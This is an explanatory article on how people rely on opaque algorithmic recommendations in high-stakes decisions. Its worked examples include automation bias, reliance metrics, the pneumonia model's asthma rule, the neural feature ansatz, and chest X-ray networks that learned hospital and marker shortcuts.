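# Interpretability and human reliance on opaque algorithmic recommendations in high-stakes decisions

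## What it means to rely on a recommendation nobody can explain

A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks options while a person makes the formal decision. Hospitals use these systems to flag suspicious scans, courts use them to score defendants awaiting trial, and armed forces use them to sort radar tracks. Many newer systems give no reasons that a person could check. Researchers who study reliance examine when people follow the recommendations, when they reject them, and how well they can tell which ones they should follow.

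An air-defence officer might see a new track on a screen labelled "hostile, 87%" and have a minute to decide whether to fire. If the score is well calibrated, 87 of every 100 tracks with that label turn out to be hostile, but the officer cannot tell from the screen whether this is one of them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines "human in the loop" as an arrangement where people review and approve actions before a system carries them out. Here, that arrangement gives the officer authority over the decision but no grounds for making it.

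### Readable and opaque models

A points checklist would let the officer check the recommendation. Suppose it adds three points when an aircraft fails to answer an identification signal, two for high speed and two for leaving the civil air corridor, and labels anything above five points hostile. An aircraft that meets all three criteria scores seven. The officer can redo the sum, see that three of the points come from the missing answer, and remember that a friendly squadron reported broken transponders that morning. Without those three points, the aircraft scores four and is not labeled hostile. The checklist is a readable model, meaning one simple enough that a person can inspect its full calculation. With an opaque model, the person who must act on an output cannot read the reasons for it.

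Most opaque models in current use are neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a large set of past examples. Features are the pieces of information the network uses. Some are inputs, such as an aircraft's speed, and others form inside the network, such as a shape in an image. Nobody writes down a rule like "three points for no answer", and the equivalent of such a rule may be spread across millions of weights.

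Interpretability is the degree to which people can find out how a model reaches its outputs. The word also refers to the research that tries to find this out. A developer may want to know how the network works in general, but the officer wants to know, within the minute, why this particular track scored 87%.

### Three sources of opacity

In a January 2016 article, Jenna Burrell of UC Berkeley's School of Information distinguished three sources of opacity. DataEthics' *How the machine ‘thinks’*, which announced the article, remarked that the word "algorithm" had by then moved from computer science into ordinary business talk. Complaints about opaque algorithms often treated quite different problems as one.

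One source of opacity is secrecy. A company protects a trade secret, or an air force fears that an enemy who knew the scoring rules would learn to evade them. Even a seven-point checklist is opaque to the officer if the manufacturer will not reveal the points, but disclosing them would solve the problem.

Another reason people can't explain a recommendation is lack of training. Even when the code is public, most officers, judges and doctors never learn to read code and statistics. Teaching them helps, and so does having an expert read the model for them.

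The last is complexity. An engineer can have the code and every weight and still be unable to say why the track scored 87%. Burrell traced this to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over many dimensions at once and the scale on which people reason. Later writers usually treat complexity as the most worrying of the three because neither disclosure nor teaching removes it.

The officer sees the same screen in all three cases, and more than one source of opacity can be present at once. A contractor may keep secret a network that its own engineers cannot interpret, in which case declassifying it would leave the officer no better informed.

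### Reliance and stated trust

Reliance means letting a recommendation determine one's decision. Researchers measure it by behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude that they usually measure with a questionnaire. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn against treating one as a stand-in for the other, since a person may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or express great trust in it mainly because it tends to agree with them.

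People's self-reported reliance on an AI system is only loosely related to how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between the two was 0.425, so self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. A hospital or an army that surveys its staff about their confidence in a new system therefore learns fairly little about how they will use it.

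### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output more weight than its reliability warrants. The idea comes from research on cockpit automation that the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier did with NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on part of that work, distinguishes two errors. People make an error of commission when they follow an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or in spite of that information, as when an officer fires on a friendly aircraft because the screen labels it hostile. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it, as when an officer overlooks an incoming missile because the screen never labelled it. Errors of omission are easy to leave out of the statistics because there was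 no recommendation to follow.

In Skitka's study, students flying a simulated aircraft followed about four of six wrong directives from an automated aid, even though the experimenters had told them that their other instruments were always accurate. The students also rated the aid as less reliable than it was, so a questionnaire would have wrongly suggested that they were unlikely to rely on it too much. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found automation bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

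People also rely on faulty output from systems that don't use AI. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, and how the people using its output accepted the errors despite substantial evidence that the output was wrong.

People can also rely too little on automation. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underutilisation "disuse". They found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of a breast-screening test that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have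 cancer, then among 1,000 women the test finds eight of the ten cancers but also flags 99 healthy women, so only about 7% of the positive results are true. An operator whose alerts are false this often has good reason to doubt each one, and may end up ignoring a real one.

Algorithm aversion is a narrower idea. It is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice despite evidence that it is the better guide. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term in its present sense in *Algorithm Aversion*. Their participants chose whether to tie a bonus to a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts chose it less often, even when they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation is that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. In the first study, participants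 chose once for all ten forecasts that followed, so the study measured their choice of method. Someone who accepts a system in general may still reject its good advice in a particular case, and measuring that requires counting individual decisions.

### One hundred decisions

Over-reliance is following a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Suppose a model labels 100 tracks as friendly or hostile and gets 80 right. An officer who would get 70 right alone sees every label, and follows 64 of the 80 right ones and 12 of the 20 wrong ones.

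Over-reliance is then 12/20, or 60%, and under-reliance is 16/80, or 20%. With only two options, rejecting a wrong label gives the right answer, so the officer and the model together get 64 + 8 = 72 right, two more than the officer alone and eight fewer than the model alone.

Sixteen of the officer's 24 overrides, the decisions that depart from the system's recommendation, turned a right answer into a wrong one, even though over-reliance is the officer's main fault judged by the rates. An officer who had followed every label would have scored the worst possible over-reliance, 20 out of 20, but got 80 cases right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points to this contradiction in published experiments. A team that does better than the person alone but worse than the model alone appears to under-rely on the model, yet researchers who sort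 the team's errors often attribute most of the loss to wrong advice that people accepted.

One problem is that the rates depend on how each decision turned out, while the officer had to decide using what was visible at the time. Following a wrong label does not prove automation bias if nothing distinguished it from the correct ones. The rates also give every mistake equal weight. If shooting down a friendly airliner is far worse than letting a hostile drone through, maximising the number of right answers is the wrong goal, so Guo and colleagues measure errors by how serious their consequences are.

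### Why agreement does not show influence

The officer's final decision matched the model's label in 76 of 100 cases. An officer who had never seen the labels would also have matched many of them, because the officer and the model are each right more often than not. The number of matches doesn't measure how often the officer relied on the model, since it doesn't distinguish advice that changed a decision from advice that repeated what the officer already thought.

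Two officers with the same final results show how much this matters. Each would get 70 right working alone, and neither changes an answer when the model gives the same one.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone, on the 80 tracks the model gets right | 62 | 50 |
| Right alone, on the 20 tracks the model gets wrong | 8 | 20 |
| Changes from wrong to right after seeing the label | 2 | 14 |
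| Changes from right to wrong after seeing the label | 0 | 12 |
| Right in the end | 72 | 72 |

The model changed two of Officer A's decisions and 26 of Officer B's. Both have an over-reliance of 12/20 on the final count, but without the model Officer A would still have made all 12 mistakes and Officer B would have made none of them.

Good experiments therefore record a judgment before the advice and another after it. von Felten and colleagues use a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues that keeps only the cases where the first judgment and the advice differ and one of them is right. Where the advice is right, the person either switches to it or wrongly stays put; where the advice is wrong, the person either holds firm or gives way. Cases of initial agreement drop out, because they reveal nothing about reliance. Guo and colleagues build the same restriction into a formula. They define the level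 of reliance as

$$\gamma = \Pr[\,a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}\,]$$

where *a* is the final decision, *y*<sup>AI</sup> the model's recommendation and *y*<sup>H</sup> the person's own first judgment. In words, it is the probability of going with the model given that one had disagreed with it. Officer A disagrees with the model 26 times and gives way twice, so γ is about 8%. Officer B disagrees 50 times and gives way 26 times, which makes 52%.

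Guo and colleagues then compare a person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and divide the person's shortfall into two parts. One part comes from following the model too often or too rarely overall, and the other from following it on the wrong occasions. Officer A made only two changes, both good, and so followed the model too rarely. Officer B often followed the model, but on the wrong occasions. If Officer B had chosen at random which 26 disagreements to yield on, the average result would have been about 75 right answers instead of 72. More confidence in the model might be enough to help Officer A, but Officer B needs a way to tell good recommendations from bad ones, which an explanation of the model's reasons is supposed to provide.

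The before-and-after design has become the norm, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use it. But having to commit to an answer first may make people think harder than they would at work, where the label and the track often appear on the screen together. Von Felten and colleagues also noticed that repeated exposure to a model could influence the judgments people made before seeing its next piece of advice, so the baseline can drift. In addition, 20 of the 22 experiments recruited novices, mostly lay people and online crowd workers, who were not responsible for a real patient, defendant or aircraft.

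## A pneumonia model that learned asthma lowers the risk of death

In the mid-1990s, American researchers tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Home treatment is cheaper and, for mildly ill patients, safer. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) reports on their work with the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals. About 11% of the patients died. The researchers built eight kinds of model from 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included a neural network, a statistical formula called logistic regression, and a program that learned if-then rules.

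On one of the project's datasets, the rule-learning program learned a rule that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The 1997 paper does not mention the rule, and the well-known account comes from Caruana, who had worked on the project. His team found the same pattern when they trained a new model on the original 14,199 records.

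The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death accurately described the records, but it would have been dangerous as a guide to treatment. The models received only what doctors had found around the time of admission, not the care that followed. A hospital that used such a model to choose whom to send home would send home people with asthma, depriving them of the intensive care that had kept such patients alive. Cooper and colleagues knew of the general problem. They had no records of patients treated at home, so they had to assume that anyone very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. That assumption is false for people with asthma. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have tested it, but the researchers considered this unethical because it would have sent some severely ill people home.

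Testing the model on the 4,352 test patients could not reveal the problem either. They came from the same hospitals and received the same care as the training patients, so a model with the asthma rule would tend to score better on them than a model without it. Caruana (2017) later imagined a model with data on a million patients and excellent test results, and argued that it would still be unsafe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

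### Why the project dropped the neural network

The researchers inferred that the neural network had learned the asthma rule, rather than finding it by inspecting the network, because a less accurate rule-learning program had learned it. They could have repaired that fault, for instance by removing the asthma input or retraining without the asthma patients, but according to Caruana and colleagues, they were more worried about faults they did not know of. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive unusually aggressive care, and the network could then have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk without anyone noticing. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single number that the researchers could see and change.

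The loss in accuracy depends on the dataset and the measure. Caruana and colleagues used the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one dataset the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, a gap of 0.09. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, the gap was only about 0.02.

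Cooper and colleagues used a measure closer to the practical decision, the death rate among the patients each model ranked as safest. Among the roughly 30% of patients each model ranked safest, fewer than 1.5% died. Across all the percentages they examined, no two models' death rates differed by more than one percentage point. They estimated that showing a reliable difference from logistic regression would take about 450,000 patients on average. On that dataset, at least, the project gave up very little by avoiding the neural network.

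### Training step by step

During training, the model makes predictions, and the training program measures the error, calculates how each weight affects it, and changes every weight slightly to reduce it. These steps repeat many times. A toy example shows how they lead to the asthma rule.

Suppose that 100 patients have asthma, of whom 5 die, and another 100 do not, of whom 11 die. The model has one input, *x*, which is 1 for a patient with asthma and 0 for anyone else. It has two adjustable numbers, an asthma weight *w* and a constant *b*, and it turns them into a probability of death:

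$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+wx)}}$$

This is logistic regression, which is also the simplest neural network. The sum *b* + *wx* is the natural logarithm of the odds of death, so a sum of zero means even odds. Both *b* and *w* start at zero, so the model at first gives every patient a 50% chance of dying.

The error for one patient is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, so it is large when that probability was low. Training adjusts the constant *b* and the asthma weight *w* to reduce the average error. The gradient is the pair of slopes that measure how fast the average error rises as *b* or *w* increases. If *y* is 1 for a patient who died and 0 for a survivor, the slope for *b* is the average of *p* − *y* over all patients, and the slope for *w* is the average of (*p* − *y*)*x*.

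The model predicts 50 deaths among the 100 patients with asthma, and 5 occur. Dividing the excess of 45 by all 200 patients gives a slope of 0.225 for the asthma weight. Patients without asthma add nothing to this slope because their *x* is zero. The model predicts 100 deaths across both groups and 16 occur, so the slope for the constant is 84/200, or 0.42.

Both slopes are positive, so lowering both numbers reduces the error. The update subtracts each slope multiplied by a step size, called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1, training proceeds like this:

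| Updates made | Constant | Asthma weight | Predicted risk with asthma | Predicted risk without asthma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | −0.42 | −0.225 | 34% | 40% |
| 2 | −0.71 | −0.37 | 25% | 33% |
| End of training | −2.09 | −0.85 | 5% | 11% |

Training ends when both slopes reach zero, which happens when the predicted deaths match the actual deaths in each group. The constant is then ln(11/89), about −2.09, and the asthma weight is ln[(5/95)/(11/89)], about −0.85. That weight multiplies the odds of death by about 0.43.

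The calculation did not use the reason the patients survived. Even if 20 of the 100 people with asthma would have died at home, the 200 records would be the same and the weight would still be −0.85. More records from the same hospitals would only make the estimate more precise. But in a model this small, a doctor can see the minus sign and replace the weight with zero or a positive number.

### Why the weights of a larger network are hard to read

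The 1997 network had 63 inputs, a hidden layer of eight units and one output, with about 600 weights. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs, passes the sum through a curve, multiplies the result by another weight and sends it to the output. Training works as in the toy example, except that backpropagation finds the slopes for the earlier weights. It works backwards from the output, multiplying the slopes along each path between a weight and the error. Training took 20,000 passes through the data, or about 24 hours on a workstation of the time. Cooper and colleagues noted that it was difficult at the time to inspect the network to see what it had learned, or to add medical knowledge that the data lacked.

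In such a network, asthma has eight outgoing weights instead of one. It might raise the predicted risk through three of the units and lower it through the other five, by amounts that depend on the patient's age and blood pressure. A doctor therefore could not fix the error by finding and correcting a single negative weight.

The size of a weight can also be misleading. Many modern networks use ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose asthma enters one of these units with a weight of 2, and the unit feeds the final score with a weight of −0.4. If the patient has asthma and no other input affects the unit, the score changes by 2 × −0.4 = −0.8. The change would be the same if the incoming weight were doubled to 4 and the outgoing weight halved to −0.2.

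The same trick works with any number of inputs, because doubling all of a ReLU unit's incoming weights doubles its output. A large weight therefore does not by itself show that an input is important, since two networks can make identical predictions for every possible patient even when the asthma weight in one is a thousand times that in the other.

Weight decay, a common training setting, narrows this freedom by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Among networks that compute the same function, training then favours those with a smaller sum. In the example, the squares of 2 and −0.4 add up to 4.16. Weights of 0.89 and −0.89 have the same effect on the score, but their squares add up to 1.6. The trained weights may therefore carry some information about importance, if one knows which of the equivalent networks training tends to reach.

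### The neural feature ansatz

The best-known proposal about this is the neural feature ansatz, from *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022). An ansatz is an educated guess at the form of a solution, and this one is that each layer of a network learns to amplify the features that most influence the network's output.

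The measure of influence is again a gradient, but this time the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs. For a patient *x*, ∇*f*(*x*) lists how much the output *f* would change if each input changed slightly. Take a model whose score gives asthma a weight of −0.85 and age a weight of 2. Its gradient is (−0.85, 2) for every patient. Multiplying each entry by itself and by the other gives a small table, called the outer product:

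$$\nabla f\,\nabla f^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & -1.7 \\ -1.7 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries are the squared influence of asthma and of age. The entry of −1.7 is negative because the two inputs push the score in opposite directions. In a network with hidden layers the gradient differs from patient to patient, so one averages the tables over the *n* patients in the data. The ansatz is that this average is roughly proportional to a table calculated from the layer's weights *W*:

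$$W^{\top}W \;\propto\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}$$

Each diagonal entry of *W*<sup>⊤</sup>*W* is the sum of one input's squared outgoing weights. The same formula applies to deeper layers, with the previous layer's outputs in place of *x*. If the ansatz is right, training tends to reach a weight setting where the heavily weighted inputs are the influential ones, even though other settings compute the same function.

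Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this by training networks with five hidden layers on 121 classification tasks. The median correlation between the two sides of the formula was above 0.85. In four tasks with photographs of faces, the correlation for the first layer was at least 0.97. The right-hand side depends only on how sensitive the output is to the inputs, so they could calculate it without examining the weights. This calculation showed that one network relied mainly on people's eyes to judge whether they wore lipstick.

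They also applied the formula to kernel machines, which predict by comparing a new case with the training cases and do not normally learn which inputs to emphasise. Their recursive feature machine fits a kernel machine, calculates the average table, uses it to stretch the influential inputs and shrink the others, and then fits again. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the table from a first, crude fit already identifies the combinations of inputs that the answer depends on. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) analyses the linear case and lists applications, including monitoring and steering AI models.

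Pasternak (2025), in *K-Inverse-RFM*, found that recursive feature machines, which resemble neural networks in some respects, performed worse than neural networks on arithmetic problems when the training data contained wrong labels or very unequal numbers of each kind of example. Transforming the training labels reduced or eliminated the difference.

### Where the ansatz holds and where it fails

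Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved the ansatz only for special ways of training, and later work has studied when it holds. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved a version of it for linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. If such a network has *L* layers, the first layer's *W*<sup>⊤</sup>*W* equals the average gradient table raised to the power 1/*L*. This requires neighbouring layers to be balanced in size, either from the start or through weight decay during training.

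Tansley and colleagues also constructed a small network for which the ansatz is false. It passes each of two inputs through its own ReLU unit and adds the results. No unit mixes the inputs, so the off-diagonal entries of *W*<sup>⊤</sup>*W* are zero. But in a quarter of the data both inputs are positive and both affect the output, so the off-diagonal entries of the gradient table are not zero, and raising the table to a power does not remove them. Adding a third unit with an outgoing weight of zero can make the ansatz hold exactly, even though that unit has no effect on any prediction.

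Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replaced the guess with a derivation. When training with weight decay has finished, the pull of the data on each weight exactly balances the pull towards zero. From this they obtained

$$W^{\top}W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\nabla_h \ell_i)\,h_i^{\top}$$

where *h*<sub>*i*</sub> is the layer's input for example *i*, ∇<sub>*h*</sub>ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> is the gradient of the error with respect to that input, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. For a common class of kernel machines they showed that this formula and the ansatz have nearly the same structure, which helps to explain why the guess usually works.

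They then built a case in which the two differ. The network has to learn the function 0.02*x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub>*x*<sub>4</sub>, but *x*<sub>3</sub> and *x*<sub>4</sub> are both zero in all but about one example in 100,000. In nearly all the data, only *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> affect the output, so the average gradient table highlights those two. The trained network still needs its largest weights for *x*<sub>3</sub> and *x*<sub>4</sub>, because the coefficient on their product is fifty times as large. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the ansatz scored below 0.068 and the derived formula scored 0.994.

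A hospital could have the same problem, because an average over all patients barely reflects an input that determines the prediction for a very rare patient. The derived formula matches the weights well only near the end of training, so it does not explain how the features emerged.

*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain this by studying an idealised form of training that starts from very small weights. Each layer selects features that correlate strongly with the answer and are simple to compute from the previous layer. It can learn a feature once that correlation stands out from the noise in the data. A yes-or-no input that correlates directly with survival, as asthma did, is about as simple as a feature can be.

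Checking the average gradient table would probably not have shown the pneumonia researchers that their model had learned asthma lowers the risk of death. The diagonal entry for asthma is 0.72 whether the weight is −0.85 or +0.85, because squaring removes the sign. A doctor would not have been surprised to see that asthma influenced the prediction. The only hint would have been the negative entry for asthma and age, which somebody would have had to know to look for.

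### The readable model that exposed the rule

For their 2015 study, Caruana and colleagues used a generalized additive model, a readable model that is more flexible than logistic regression. With the 46 inputs of the pneumonia data it has the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{46}(x_{46})$$

where β<sub>0</sub> is a constant. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight, so every *f* is a straight line. In a generalized additive model the data determine the shape of each *f*. The curve for age, for example, is flat up to 50, climbs slowly until 66 and then steeply until about 90. A doctor can look at all 46 graphs, and can work out a patient's score by reading one height from each and adding them up. Caruana and colleagues also added ten terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, chosen from 1,035 possible pairs. People can read each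 of these as a heat map.

The readable model was at least as accurate as the opaque methods in the comparison. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.846 and 0.849 for two methods that combine many decision trees and 0.843 for logistic regression. The comparison did not include a neural network. If the 1990s network was about 0.02 better than logistic regression on these patients, its AUC would have been about 0.86, roughly the same as the readable model's.

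The graph for asthma showed a lower risk, just as the rule had. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, which the researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. An expert who confirmed this could delete the term or redraw its graph. The graph for heart rate had a gap between 40 and 120, which led the researchers to discover that the database stored both normal and missing heart rates as zero.

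The model learned the asthma pattern even though it was readable. People recognised the mistake because they already knew that asthma was dangerous, but they had no such knowledge for other graphs. The predicted risk jumps at ages 67 and 86, for example, and Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether the causes were retirement, a change in how doctors treat the very old, or chance. They also warned that the graphs show correlations, and that adding or removing an input changes the other graphs. If someone removed asthma and retrained the model, part of the same pattern might appear under wheezing.

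A model can also be too large for doctors to inspect in full. The same study included a model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms, each with its own graph. No doctor will study that many graphs, so Caruana and colleagues proposed showing only the terms that matter most for each patient. This helps a doctor understand one patient's prediction, but it makes it easier to overlook an error that affects a small group.

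### Whether to use only readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should use an opaque model if a readable one performs as well. Her paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, mainly argues against keeping the opaque model and attaching a separate, simpler explanation to it. An explanation that agreed with the model in every case could replace it. If the explanation agrees in only 90% of cases, it is wrong about the model in the other 10%, and a person relying on it can't tell which cases those are.

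Rudin also denied that readable models must be less accurate. She argued that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age or blood pressure, and researchers have prepared the data carefully. One reason she gave is that people who can read a model find and correct mistakes in the data. The pneumonia results, including the discovery about heart rates, fit this claim well.

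Accuracy matters to patients, and Cooper (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, stressed the importance of seeking the highest possible predictive performance. The usual reply to Rudin is that readable models can be much less accurate on images and text. A colour photograph of 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 input values, so a generalized additive model would need 27,648 graphs. Each would show how one pixel's brightness in one colour affects the answer, but almost everything depends on how neighbouring pixels combine. Adding graphs for pairs of values would not help much, because there are about 382 million pairs and a recognisable shape involves far more than two pixels. Text raises a similar difficulty, because the word "pneumonia" in a doctor's note means something different after "no sign of".

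Hidden layers are useful because they build the missing features. According to Dandi and colleagues, depth lets a network turn a pattern that is complicated in the raw input into one that is simple in a later layer. This is consistent with Rudin's rule, which covers only cases where a readable model performs as well, but it means the rule applies less often in radiology than in a pneumonia ward with a table of test results. Rudin's answer was to design networks with readable parts, such as one that identifies a bird by comparing regions of the photograph with stored examples. A user can see which regions the network matched, but nobody can easily read how it calculated the similarity.

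The pneumonia models received the X-ray results as seven yes-or-no findings, such as fluid around the lung or a collapsed lobe. People had already read the X-rays, and trained staff had copied the findings from the patients' records. A network that takes the X-ray image itself as input has to form its own features from the pixels.

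## Chest X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

A network can learn features from an X-ray that have nothing to do with the lungs. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a standard image network, with about seven million weights, on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC for pneumonia was 0.931 on new patients from those two places, but 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

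Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%). Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia X-rays, while the NIH supplied 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia. Zech and colleagues calculated that a model that used only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, would have an AUC of 0.861. When they tested their network on each hospital separately, it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Much of the network's 0.931 apparently came from telling the hospitals apart.

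The researchers trained a second network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the small metal marker that radiographers place in the corner of the image to show left or right, because its style differed between hospitals. But the marker wasn't necessary. When the researchers divided each image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty. They suspected that the network was detecting subtle differences in how each hospital takes, processes and compresses its images.

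Using data from only one hospital does not solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41%, against 33% in the emergency department), so the type of scanner was a clue to the diagnosis.

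### Changing the pneumonia rates

A network that can recognise the hospital may not use that information to predict pneumonia. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
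|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, knowing the hospital didn't help, and the network did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. The further apart the rates were, the better it did at the training hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a clue, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. Part of the original gap in rates may also have come from the labels, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted a case as pneumonia even if the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

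### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, many research groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a typical one. Like the earlier groups, they used different sources for positive and negative X-rays, taking 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Because the source matched the diagnosis exactly, the network could identify positive images from any systematic difference between the sources, such as arrows that journals had added.

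They also built a second dataset from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, expecting it to contain fewer such clues. Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same dataset, but only 0.70 or 0.76 on the other, depending on the training dataset. Since guessing scores 0.5, the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. Simpler models also performed worse on the other dataset. The gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in them, so different definitions of "positive" did not explain it.

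The researchers then edited individual X-rays. In one pair, they swapped the left-right markers of a patient with COVID-19 and one without. The network's estimate for the patient without COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The estimate for the other patient fell, but only from 99.995% to 98.8%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four raised the negative patient's estimate by more than the marker did. The positive patients' shoulders tended to be at the top edge of the image, and moving another negative patient's shoulders there also raised the estimate, from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 120.

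The networks had probably also learned some real signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that these signs accounted for only a minority of the performance, though they inferred this from several results rather than measuring it directly.

With better data, a network can stay accurate elsewhere. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from the network's own hospital system and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside datasets. These scores are lower than the 0.99 of other networks, so a hospital comparing published scores would have preferred those networks.

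### Why training favours shortcuts and ordinary tests miss them

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere. Asthma was a shortcut in the pneumonia records. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, hospital routines and imbalances between patient groups among the common sources of shortcuts in medical images.

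Training reduces a network's prediction error, and any clue that helps do this can be learned, whether or not it is medical. A marker has sharp edges and tends to appear in the same part of the image, while pneumonia can be a faint haze of any shape. Researchers often shrink X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels to fit standard networks, and Zech and colleagues pointed out that this removes some of the detail radiologists use.

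Once a network has learned a shortcut, further training does less to teach it other features. In the asthma example, each patient's influence on a weight was proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. At the start of training, the gap is 0.5. If the marker alone lets the network give a COVID-19 patient a 99% probability, the gap is 0.01, and that patient's X-ray changes the weights for lung features only a fiftieth as much as it did at the start.

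Researchers usually test a network on patients set aside at random before training. This catches overfitting, in which a network memorises its training cases and does badly on new ones. It misses shortcuts such as the hospital marker, as it missed the asthma rule, because the test patients come from the same hospitals as the training patients. Zech and colleagues obtained their 0.931 from such a test.

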